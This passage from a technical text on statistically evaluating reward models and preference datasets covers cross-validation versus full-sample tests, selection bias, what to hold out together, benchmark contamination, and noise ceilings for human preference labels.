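An analyst who only wants to know whether a relation exists doesn't need cross-validation. Classical tests, such as the F-test for a regression, use the whole sample and account for the number of fitted weights. They often detect relations that held-out scores miss.

In Example A, if the five features explain 18.5% of the variance in the ratings, the expected leave-one-out R² is zero, so on average the regression is no better than predicting the mean. With normal features and noise, an F-test at the 5% level would still detect the relation in about 38% of samples. That is too few for reliable detection, but far more than the 5% of null datasets in which the test gives a false alarm. The leave-one-out R² can be zero despite a real relation because errors in the estimated weights lower it.

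Example B allows an exact comparison of three tests. The first counts the choices that favour worked examples and assumes the analyst predicted that direction beforehand. The second is a permutation test on the leave-one-out accuracy. The third uses ten pairs to choose the direction (at random if they are tied) and the other ten to test it.

| Test | Significant result | False positives | Detects a 60:40 preference |
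|---|---|---|---|
| Count, direction predicted | at least 14 of 20 for worked examples | 5.8% | 25.0% |
| Leave-one-out accuracy | at least 75% | 4.1% | 12.7% |
| Train on ten, test on ten | at least 8 of 10 correct | 5.5% | 12.6% |

None of these tests is powerful, but the direct count detects the preference about twice as often as the other two, with a similar rate of false positives. Leave-one-out accuracy doesn't use the predicted direction, since it is high for a strong majority in either direction. Splitting the data has the same drawback and also makes the test set small.

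Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, compare full-sample and held-out tests in economic forecasting. They show that with suitable critical values, both kinds of test have the right rate of false positives in large samples. In most of the cases they compared, the full-sample test had more power, especially when theory predicted the sign of the weight. A relation that is significant in the full sample but doesn't improve forecasts of later data, which economists often call spurious, can therefore be real but missed by a weak held-out test. Their theory is about large samples and time series, and they compared full-sample tests with single splits and step-by-step forecasts rather than leave-one-out.

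Rosenblatt and colleagues studied classification. Instead of testing accuracy, they tested directly whether two classes have the same average features, using versions of Hotelling's T² test, which extends the t-test to several features at once. In simulations with 40 observations and 23 features, the direct tests generally had more power than permutation tests on cross-validated accuracy. They then used recordings of brain activity from about 200 people, each of whom had heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. The direct test found 1,232 brain regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound. The accuracy test found 441, including 399 of the same regions. Both tests used the same permutation scheme and control of false discoveries.

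They give several reasons for the loss of power:

- Accuracy can take only as many values as there are test observations, and it doesn't register how close each prediction was.
- Holding data out leaves less for training or testing.
- The amount of regularization that is best for prediction can be too much for detection.
- The simulated classes differed in their averages, which is the kind of difference that the direct tests are designed to detect.

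The last reason limits how far the result generalises. When the simulated difference lay in directions where the features varied little, neither kind of test was clearly better.

The loss of power can be large even in theory. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) proves that, for normal data with a known covariance, the power of an accuracy test improves with sample size at the best possible rate, but notes that the test may lose a constant factor, which could matter in small samples. Rosenblatt and colleagues deduce from this work that a test using half the data for training and half for testing needs at least 6.3 times as many observations as Hotelling's test to reach the same power. Leave-one-out should lose less power because it trains on nearly all the data.

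For preference pairs, the corresponding direct test checks whether the average of d, the preferred reply's features minus the rejected one's, is zero. Large reward models don't have a simple test of this kind. An accuracy test is also the right choice when the question is about a particular predictor, such as one a developer wants to deploy. For such cases, Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend replacing K-fold with a bootstrap version of leave-one-out. This method trains models on many random samples drawn with replacement, tests each on the observations missing from its sample, and averages the results. Its finer-grained score increased power in their simulations, though not to the level of the direct tests.

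### The Clark–West adjustment

Another option is to keep the held-out predictions and correct for the error added by estimating the weights. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, developed such a correction for economic forecasts. They compare a small model, such as the mean, with a larger one that contains it, such as a regression. When the true values of the extra weights are zero, estimating them gives the larger model a higher expected error, so a test for equal errors is biased against it.

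Let y be a rating, ŷ₁ the prediction of the small model and ŷ₂ the prediction of the larger one. For each held-out rating, the analyst calculates

f = (y − ŷ₁)² − [(y − ŷ₂)² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²].

The last term, the squared gap between the two predictions, is the adjustment. The analyst averages f over all held-out ratings and divides that average by its standard error. A result above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

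The formula simplifies to f = 2(y − ŷ₁)(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁). The average of f is positive if the regression tends to move predictions away from the mean in the right direction, even if it moves them too far. The following table gives the expected values for leave-one-out on example A.

| | Features explain nothing | Features explain 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean | 1.03σ² | 1.15σ² |
| Squared error of the regression | 1.27σ² | 1.27σ² |
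| Advantage of the regression | −0.24σ² | −0.12σ² |
| Squared gap between predictions | 0.24σ² | 0.35σ² |
| Adjusted advantage | 0 | 0.23σ² |

The regression predicts worse than the mean in both columns, but the adjusted advantage is positive only in the second. A significant Clark–West test is therefore evidence that the features are related to the ratings, but the regression may still predict new ratings worse than the mean does.

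Clark and West had no formal proof that the normal critical values are right, so they relied on tabulated distributions and simulations. In 48 sets of simulations, the adjusted test had a false positive rate between 5% and 10%, with a median of about 8%, against a target of 10%. Without the adjustment, the median was below 1%.

Those simulations used forecasts in time order, where each prediction depends only on earlier data. In leave-one-out, any two ratings help to predict each other, so the same chance agreement between them counts twice. The usual standard error ignores this double counting. A large-sample calculation for least squares gives a nominal 5% test a false positive rate of 3.4% with one feature, 6.8% with five and close to 12% with very many. A permutation test that uses the average of f as its score is safer. If the analyst codes each choice in example B as +1 or −1 and the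 small model predicts 0, f is twice the raw margin, so its average is also negative in about 68% of large null samples.

### How many test pairs a small advantage requires

Suppose a developer has a finished reward model and can collect new, independent preference pairs to test it. To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

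pairs, where p is the model's true accuracy. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True accuracy | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving a model's advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of test pairs needed to detect it. Telling 55% accuracy from 50% takes about 780 pairs, many more than most individuals will ever label. A test with 20 pairs reaches 80% power only if the model's true accuracy is about 80% or higher.

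These numbers assume a fixed model. Training the model on the same pairs requires more data, since cross-validation doesn't add judgements. A non-significant result from 50 pairs is thus compatible with a true accuracy of 50% or 60%. Reporting an interval for the accuracy shows this uncertainty, which the phrase "no better than chance" leaves out.

### The best of several models

Varoquaux's experiment with swapped labels showed that the best of many models can score well above chance without any signal. If ten models guess at random and independently on 100 test pairs, each has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best of the ten scores about 58% on average. The table gives the average best score for other numbers, using a normal approximation.

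| Test pairs | One model | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 64% | 73% |
| 100 | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 52% | 54% |

Real candidates usually share features and training data, so their predictions overlap and the inflation is smaller than this. It disappears only if they all make the same predictions.

The selection also invalidates the p-value. With one model, 59 correct out of 100 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If ten models guess independently, the chance that at least one reaches 59 is 36%, so the best of ten needs 64 correct to be significant. A permutation test corrects for this if the analyst fits all ten models to each shuffled dataset and records the best score every time. It also accounts for the overlap between the models, which a calculation that assumes independence does not.

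Holding data out is no protection by itself. Inoue and Kilian point out that a researcher who has seen a model's held-out performance can try another predictor and test again. Published scores go through the same selection, even if no one intends it, when several teams each try one idea on the same benchmark and only the successful ones publish.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the inflation on null data. They repeatedly generated 40 observations, 20 in each of two classes, each with 6,000 random features. They tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validated error and tested the tuned classifiers on 20,000 new observations.

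| Classifier | Setting tuned | Lowest cross-validated error, average | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | how far to shrink the class averages together | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | error penalty and flexibility of the boundary | 41.7% | 50.0% |

For shrunken centroids, the lowest error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. In those datasets, an analyst would have reported an accuracy above 70% for a classifier that was no better than chance. For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon correctly repeated the feature selection inside every training set, so the inflation in accuracy came entirely from the choice of two settings.

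Selection can also make the chosen model worse. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a flexible form of ridge regression on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 observations, adjusting the settings step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the average true error reached its minimum after 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further tuning fit the settings to peculiarities of the sample. Trying fewer candidates or stopping the search early can therefore improve the model as well as the estimate of its error.

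### Nested selection

To estimate the accuracy of a selected model, the analyst has to treat selection as part of the training. *Nested selection* does this with two loops of cross-validation. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Honest leave-one-out cross-validation for estimating post-tuning generalization error*, describe the version in which both loops are leave-one-out. For choosing a ridge penalty in example A, it works as follows:

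1. Set one of the 30 ratings aside.
2. Run leave-one-out on the other 29 with every candidate penalty, and choose the penalty with the smallest error.
3. Fit the regression to all 29 ratings with that penalty, and predict the rating set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the 30 ratings, then average the 30 errors.

The chosen penalty may differ between rounds. This is intended, because the average estimates the performance of the whole procedure of tuning and fitting, not of one penalty. Wang and Zou show that this estimate is exactly unbiased for a tuned model trained on n − 1 observations. With ten candidate penalties, example A takes 8,730 regressions, which is still quick. The final model comes from running steps 2 and 3 once on all 30 ratings. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone defined this procedure long before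 Varma and Simon and called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

Nested selection removed the optimism in Varma and Simon's experiment. The average estimated error for shrunken centroids on null data rose from 37.8% to 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. Distributional bias is a more likely cause of the excess than the one they give, because the two classes were exactly balanced. They attribute it to training each classifier on 39 observations instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, because on null data every classifier has a true error of 50%, whatever the size of its training set.

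How much the inner loop matters depends on the sample and the search. Cawley and Talbot compared tuning inside each training set with tuning once on all the data, using 13 benchmark datasets, most with several hundred observations or more. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. In Varma and Simon's data, which had 40 observations and no signal, the difference was 12 points. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* (2023) also found that the AUC from the tuning loop was too high, especially when the signal was weak or the sample small, and that an outer 5-fold loop reduced the bias.

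Even a bias of one point can change a comparison between methods. Cawley and Talbot found that good classifiers often differed by no more than that. They also found that the bias was greatest for methods that overfitted the selection criterion most, so using the same evaluation shortcut for every method biases some results more than others.

Nested selection can make the error estimate more variable. In simulations by Wang and Zou with 100 to 300 observations and ten candidate penalties, the lowest leave-one-out error was too optimistic, but it varied less than the nested estimate, and its typical total error was about the same or slightly smaller. The bias may therefore be tolerable for a single penalty chosen from a short list. It is much harder to defend after a search through many feature sets, or when the question is whether there is any signal at all.

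### Choosing a checkpoint

When developers train a neural reward model, they save copies of the network at intervals, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. This selection is easy to overlook, but it makes that accuracy a best-of-several score.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries. They chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 33,083 validation comparisons and avoided selection bias by reporting its accuracy on 50,719 others. Their largest model reached 64.8% on summaries of Reddit posts. The validation accuracy would also have been nearly unbiased, because the validation set was so large. At a true accuracy of 65%, its standard deviation is about 0.26 points, so choosing the best of ten equally good, independent checkpoints would raise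 it by only about 0.4 points.

With 50 validation pairs, the same calculation gives 10 points. Successive checkpoints of one network rank most pairs the same way, so the real figure will be lower, but it could still exceed the effect the developer hopes to measure.

Cross-validation makes it easier to choose a checkpoint on the same data used to report its accuracy. Suppose a developer divides 50 pairs into five folds, trains a network on four of them, keeps whichever of ten checkpoints does best on the fifth, and repeats this for each fold. If the preferences are random and the checkpoints independent, the average accuracy over the folds will be about 74%. With leave-one-out it would be 99.9%, because the developer would count a pair as correct if any of the ten checkpoints ranked it correctly.

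Nested cross-validation selects a number of training steps rather than a checkpoint, because each checkpoint comes from a particular training set. Within the four training folds, the developer runs an inner cross-validation to find the number of steps with the best average accuracy, trains a new network on all four folds for that many steps, and tests it once on the fifth. With five folds in each loop, this takes 30 training runs. If that is too much computation, the developer can fix the number of steps in advance from experience with other datasets. The network may then be slightly worse than a tuned one, but the choice will not inflate an ordinary cross-validated accuracy.

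## What must be held out together

In examples A and B, every reply or pair answers a different prompt, so we could treat the judgements as independent observations. K-fold and leave-one-out both rely on this assumption, as *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) points out. Most preference datasets violate it because the same reply may appear in several pairs, several pairs may share a prompt, and one person usually judges many pairs. The analyst then has to choose a hold-out unit, the group of judgements removed from the training set together.

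### Four replies to one prompt

Suppose a person ranks four replies to one prompt as A, B, C and D, from best to worst. An analyst turns the ranking into six preference pairs and runs leave-one-out cross-validation on them. When A–C is left out, the training set still contains A over B and B over C, which together imply A over C. A–D and B–D can be inferred in the same way. Neighbours such as A and B can't, because both beat C and D, so the other five pairs don't show which of the two ranks higher.

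A large network may be able to memorise a separate score for each reply. If it does, then with four ranked replies it orders three of the six held-out pairs correctly and ties on the other three. Counting each tie as half correct, its leave-one-out accuracy is 75%. It would score the same if the person had ranked the replies at random, and nothing it has learned would help it score a new reply. With K ranked replies the accuracy is 1 − 1/K, or 89% for nine replies.

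Leaving out a whole reply, with all three of its pairs, only partly solves the problem. A network that gives the unseen reply an average score still reaches 67% accuracy because it has learned how good the other three replies are, and any reply is more likely to beat D than to beat A. Accuracy falls to 50% only when the whole prompt is left out.

The other five pairs leak information about the sixth because the person's judgements are consistent. If the person had tossed a coin for each pair separately, there would be no leak, and the expected accuracy would be 50%. A permutation test that randomises each pair separately makes the wrong comparison. With ten random rankings of four replies, it would give the memorising network a p-value of about 0.00005. Drawing a new random ranking for each prompt corrects this, because the network's expected accuracy on the shuffled datasets is then also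 75%.

Small reward models leak less. Suppose the model has only the single weight from example B, and the data has five prompts with four replies each, two of which contain a worked example. With random rankings, leaving out one pair at a time gives an average accuracy of 54.7% on the 20 pairs that differ in this feature, while leaving out one prompt at a time gives 50%.

### Which question each unit answers

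Biologists met the same problem when predicting which proteins interact. *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (Park and Marcotte, 2012) divides test pairs into three classes. In class C1, both proteins also occur in training pairs. In C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does. For all seven methods tested, accuracy differed significantly between the classes, often by a lot.

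When they ran ordinary cross-validation on yeast and human data, more than 99% of the test pairs belonged to C1. Among the 241 million possible pairs of human proteins, only 19.2% belong to C1, 49.2% to C2 and 31.6% to C3. The cross-validated score therefore described a minority of the pairs that biologists might want to predict. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports that a later method, tested on the same yeast data, had an AUC of 0.82 for both ordinary cross-validation and C1, 0.62 for C2 and 0.61 for C3. *SPRINT* compares five methods and finds the same pattern.

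With the four ranked replies, leaving out a pair tests C1, leaving out a reply tests C2, and leaving out the prompt tests C3. The people whose preferences are recorded may also be new. *Efficient Pairwise Learning Using Kernel Ridge Regression* (Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four settings for predictions about two kinds of object. The table applies them to 10 people who have each rated the same 30 replies (300 ratings).

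| Setting | Person | Reply | Ratings left for training | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | known | known | 299 | accuracy at filling gaps in the table of ratings |
| B | known | new | 290 | accuracy on new replies for the same 10 people |
| C | new | known | 270 | accuracy for a newcomer on replies that others have rated |
| D | new | new | 261 | accuracy for a newcomer on new replies |

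To test one rating in setting D, the analyst has to drop all 30 ratings by that person and all 10 ratings of that reply, 39 in total. Stock and colleagues note that setting A is by far the most studied, because it covers problems such as recommending films from a fixed catalogue. Setting A is rarely right for a reward model, which mostly has to score replies that nobody has judged. A personal reward model needs setting B, and one meant for the general public needs setting D.

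A test on new replies should usually use new prompts too. If a prompt asks for the result of a sum, a model trained on a pair with one correct and one wrong reply could rank other replies to that prompt by looking for the same number. For preference pairs, the analyst can therefore use the same four settings with prompts in place of replies.

The choice of which unit to hold out also matters for tuning. If the inner loop of a nested cross-validation leaves out single pairs, it will favour settings that help the model memorise replies. The method in *A two-step learning approach* (Pahikkala, Stock and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by leaving out whole tasks when choosing the penalty that controls generalisation to new tasks. In the table above, a task would be a person.

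### A test set full of training pairs

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same paper, and the corrections show how much the choice of what to hold out together can matter. Kirin tested whether small linear classifiers, called probes, could use a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading, to predict which of two replies a person preferred. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer, which runs the same stack of layers four times for every token. Kirin trained only the probes and left the model unchanged. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which the two conversations in each pair are identical except for the final reply.

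The relational probe was a logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' hidden states, so it was a linear Bradley–Terry model. The first version of the paper entered each pair twice, once as the difference Δ and once as −Δ with the opposite label, and split the rows at random. Many test rows were therefore exact negatives of training rows. A probe without an intercept gets −Δ right whenever it gets Δ right, so the test accuracy on those rows was training accuracy.

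The single-response probe labelled each reply as preferred or rejected without comparing it with the other reply in its pair. The random split put that other reply in the training set for 74% of the test replies. Since the two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, the probe tended to associate the conversation with the wrong label.

| Probe | Split by row | Split by pair |
|---|---|---|
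| Relational, picking the preferred reply | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Single-response, labelling one reply | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The same mistake raised one score far above its true value and pushed the other far below chance. The low score was as misleading as the high one, because the first version used it as evidence that the language model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply. When Kirin split by pair and used both probes to rank the same pairs, their scores differed by only 0.7 points, which could easily be noise.

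The second version of the paper did split by pair, but reported only 56.5% for the relational probe. Its software had cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made the two inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs were already identical in full. The scoring rule counted all 649 ties as errors. Counting each tie as half right raised the accuracy to 60.6%.

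The first version's most striking number, 95.2% accuracy for a larger nonlinear evaluator, came from the order of the replies. Kirin had always shown that evaluator the preferred reply first during testing, and it had learned to favour the first reply. No choice of hold-out unit would have revealed this. In a rerun, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Its accuracy was 64.7% when Kirin averaged its scores over both orders.

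Kirin recommends checking the split by counting the pairs with rows on both sides, and the count must be zero.

### Rankings and labelers in InstructGPT

Developers of large reward models ran into dependent comparisons early on. To collect comparisons quickly for InstructGPT, an early family of models trained on human preferences, OpenAI asked paid labelers to rank four to nine replies to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

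Shuffling the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each reply could appear in up to eight pairs and the model saw it each time. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example fixed this and greatly improved accuracy on validation data. The pairs contain less information than their number suggests. A ranking of nine replies produces 36 pairs, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, so it carries at most about 18.5 bits of information.

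Ouyang and colleagues split the prompts by the customer who submitted them, so no customer in the validation or test data also appeared in the training data. To test whether a reward model could predict the preferences of labelers it hadn't learned from, they divided the labelers into five groups and cross-validated over the groups. Reward models trained on four groups had an accuracy of 69.6% ± 0.9% on the fifth, compared with 72.4% ± 0.4% on the labelers they learned from.

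A loss of 2.8 points is small, but the held-out labelers came from the same team of about 40 contractors as the other labelers. Everyone on the team had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and could discuss questions in a shared chat room. The experiment measures transfer to another member of that team, which is an easier test than transfer to the general public.

### Prompts shared with a benchmark

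Even a separate test set may contain prompts from the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark. RewardBench's maintainers then told them that some of the training prompts seemed to come from the benchmark. A search for shared word sequences flagged 5,402 training prompts. A language model had written many of the training prompts. The maintainers suspected that it had been trained on the benchmark's prompts, which is the most likely explanation for the overlap.

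The same search also flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K, a collection that many reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard had used, and 2,394 in the Nectar dataset.

Surprisingly, removing most of the flagged pairs improved the scores slightly. The average on RewardBench rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. A shared prompt reveals the answer to a test pair only if the training data also contain similar replies with similar labels, so overlapping prompts are a reason to check a score but don't prove that it is too high. Writing new prompts is safer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen prompts from people, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from popular evaluations.

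An analyst with 50 preference pairs may take the features from a large public reward model and fit only a few weights. If the large model's training data included those pairs, its features may already encode which responses were preferred. Cross-validation can't detect this because it refits the few weights in each fold but never retrains the large model.

### Preprocessing before the split

Held-out judgements can also leak through steps the analyst takes before splitting the data, and steps that use the labels distort the results most. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, tried to distinguish 40 people with Parkinson's disease from 19 without it, using 22,277 measurements of gene activity in blood. When they chose the 50 most promising measurements using data from all 59 people, the cross-validated AUC was 0.998. When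 they chose 50 separately within each training set, it was 0.711.

They also chose measurements by variance, which doesn't involve the diagnosis. Doing this before the split rather than inside the training sets made no difference (AUC 0.502 versus 0.518). They conclude that only selection based on labels is a problem, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because the classifier was no better than chance either way. In the version with 1,000 measurements, the penalty had shrunk every weight to zero, so the choice of measurements couldn't have affected the predictions.

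*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that even preprocessing that doesn't use labels can bias the score, sometimes substantially and in either direction. It studies selecting features by variance, rescaling features and merging rare categories. The bias arises because the held-out observations help determine the transformation, whereas new observations will not. Of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated predictions, seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first. As with feature selection, the remedy is to fit these steps on the training set only. Kirin did this when compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers for a later experiment.

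Centring ratings is a less obvious case. Some people give higher ratings than others, so an analyst may subtract each person's mean from their ratings before splitting. This step uses the held-out labels because the mean includes them. Suppose each person gave five ratings, and the model predicts each person's mean. Its expected squared error is 1.25σ² if the mean comes from the other four ratings, but 0.8σ² if it includes the held-out one, where σ² is the variance of one person's ratings. With 30 ratings per person, the two figures are 1.03σ² and 0.97σ².

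### How many independent units there are

In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Likewise, 300 preference pairs from 10 people count as only 10 units for a claim about new people. If the claim is about how those same 10 people judge new prompts, each different prompt counts as one unit.

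The resulting loss of precision depends on how much people differ. Suppose an analyst tests a finished reward model on new pairs, and the model's accuracy averages 60% across the population, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people.

| People | Pairs per person | Total pairs | Standard error of the measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 3.3 points |
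| 10 | 30 | 300 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |

The 300 pairs from 10 people give about as precise an estimate as 136 pairs from 136 different people. Collecting more pairs from the same 10 people cannot reduce the standard error below 3.2 points, so even 10,000 pairs from them give a less precise estimate than one pair from each of 300 people.

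*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated a more extreme case, in which each person has one label, such as a diagnosis, and between 8 and 30 records. There was no real effect in the simulated data, and each person's records were always kept in the same fold. A test that treated records as independent still gave a significant result in 70% to 80% of the simulated studies, instead of the intended 5%. Increasing the number of people from 20 to 80 didn't help. Resampling whole people reduced the false positives to between 10% and 17%. A permutation test that shuffled the labels between people and repeated the whole analysis reduced them to between 2.5% and 10%.

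The problem is usually less severe than this for preference pairs, because one person's choices vary from pair to pair. But the extreme case arises when an analyst asks whether a rater trait, such as age, predicts what raters like, because each rater has only one age no matter how many pairs they judge.

### The cost of larger units

Larger hold-out units leave fewer independent tests and often smaller training sets. With 10 people, leaving one out removes a tenth of the data, and the score is an average over only 10 results. In the example above, a 95% interval based on the 10 people's separate accuracies would be about 60% ± 9.5 points. Treating the 300 pairs as independent would give about ± 5.5 points. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), which uses radio recordings cut into many segments, likewise concludes that the score's precision depends on the number of recordings,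 not the number of segments.

Splitting the data by the wrong unit can produce a score that looks more reliable than one from the right unit. Datta and Miranda Soberanis predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings of 42 people, with about 140 recordings per person. When they split by recording, R² was 0.105, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across folds. When they split by person, it was −0.037, with a standard deviation of 0.085. The first score was stable because every fold contained the same people. Age contributed most to the predictions, which they take as a sign that the model had mainly learned to recognise patients.

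Small groups can also make the folds unreliable. In another of their datasets, only 8 of the 32 people were healthy, so some folds contained just one or two healthy people and gave very erratic AUCs. They also found that shuffling the rows and rerunning GroupKFold, a scikit-learn tool that keeps groups together, produced the same folds ten times in a row. An analyst who repeated the cross-validation this way would see no split noise and might conclude that the score was very stable.

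The largest unit isn't always the right one to hold out. According to *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024), leaving out single observations gives too optimistic a score for new groups, such as new people. But according to *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019), leaving out whole groups is appropriate when the new cases are uncorrelated with the training data. If a reward model will keep serving the same 10 people, their later judgements will be correlated with their earlier ones, so a score from leaving out people will usually be too low.

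If the reward model will serve both existing users and newcomers, the analyst can report one score for new prompts from existing users and another for new prompts from newcomers. Park and Marcotte likewise recommend reporting separate scores for their classes of protein pairs. With only two or three raters, the score for newcomers would be too imprecise to be useful, so it is better to hold out only prompts and make no claim about other people.

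## How much signal small preference datasets contain

No reward model can predict every human choice, because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach on a given kind of judgement. A reward model with 70% accuracy has little room to improve if the ceiling is 75%, but a lot if it is 95%.

### The noise ceiling for preference pairs

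For one preference pair, let q be the share of raters who prefer the more popular reply. A perfect model can do no better than pick that reply, which matches a randomly chosen rater with probability q. Two randomly chosen raters agree with each other with probability q² + (1 − q)². If we write q as ½ + e, then across all pairs

noise ceiling = ½ + average of e,

agreement = ½ + 2 × average of e².

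The agreement rate determines the average of e² but not the average of e. Suppose two raters agree on 75% of pairs, which makes the average of e² 0.125. If every pair is equally difficult, e is 0.354 for all of them and the ceiling is 85%. If raters are unanimous on half of the pairs and choose at random on the other half, the ceiling is 75%. Every other distribution of difficulty gives a ceiling between these two. In general, for an agreement rate a, the ceiling ranges from a to ½ + √((a − ½)/2).

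| Agreement between two raters | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

In the 2022 InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group of labelers about 77%. An agreement rate of 73% puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 73% and 84%. The project's reward models were about 72% accurate on the labelers they had learned from, so they may have been close to that ceiling or more than ten points below it.

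More judgements per pair narrow this range. With four raters per pair and 75% agreement, two-against-two splits make up 9% of pairs if all pairs are equally difficult, but 19% if raters choose at random on half of them. The choice of test label also matters. When the label is the majority vote of three raters, a perfect model matches it on 94% of pairs if difficulty is equal, but on only 75% if raters choose at random on half the pairs.

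A small dataset gives only a rough estimate of the accuracy ceiling. If two people judge the same 50 pairs and agree on 75% of them, the 95% interval for their agreement runs from about 63% to 87%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

Suppose a person rates the same replies twice, with independent errors of equal variance, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.6. A model's expected R² on new ratings can then be at most 0.6, and its expected correlation with them at most √0.6, or about 0.77.

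Agreement can also help with training. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Its method ranks pairs by how many raters agreed, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs with more agreement. Averaged over 30 runs, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It also matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs, although each of those pairs needed four judgements. Asking raters whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be noise (p = 0.41).

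### How many comparisons lift a model above chance

An often-quoted threshold of about 2,000 comparisons comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human raters, they had a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model choose between replies, then trained smaller reward models on its choices. Below the threshold, the smaller models' loss was hardly better than guessing. This held for every size they tried, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, though they note that some of their other internal results contradicted it. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one did not help, but four times as much data helped substantially, so the models lacked information rather than training steps.

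A reward model can have a log loss near chance and still be right more than half the time. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693. A model that is right 55% of the time, and assigns a probability of 55% to each of its choices, has a loss of 0.688. At 60%, the loss is 0.673. On a graph of losses, the last two models could look as if they had learned almost nothing.

The preferred reply was also always the one the gold model scored higher, so the labels had no noise and the highest possible accuracy was 100%. With human labels, the same models would probably have needed more data.

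The number of comparisons needed depends on how much the model has to learn from them. In example B, a single weight fitted to 20 pairs already gives an average accuracy of 56.3%. To see what happens with more weights, suppose the p features are independent with equal variance, and the analyst uses the average feature difference over n pairs as the weights. The accuracy on new pairs is then about

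Φ(δ² / √(δ² + p/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(δ) is the accuracy of the best possible weights. The table assumes that the best possible accuracy is 65%. Its last row has 4,096 features because that is the length of the list of numbers by which many language models with 8 billion parameters represent a text.

| Features | 50 pairs | 500 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs |
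|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| 4,096 | 51% | 52% | 54% | 60% |

A model with 4,096 features reaches only 54% accuracy with 2,000 pairs, while one with five good features reaches 62% with 50 pairs. This is the pairwise counterpart of the p/(m − 2) threshold for ratings. A threshold of 2,000 pairs therefore reflects Gao and colleagues' models and training method rather than human preferences. Developers who start from a model that already represents what people care about can expect a lower threshold.

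### Starting from a stronger model

*Activation steering* changes a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses it to build a reward model from at most 130 labelled examples:

1. Run the language model on the examples, each with the correct verdict, and record the average activity of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words.
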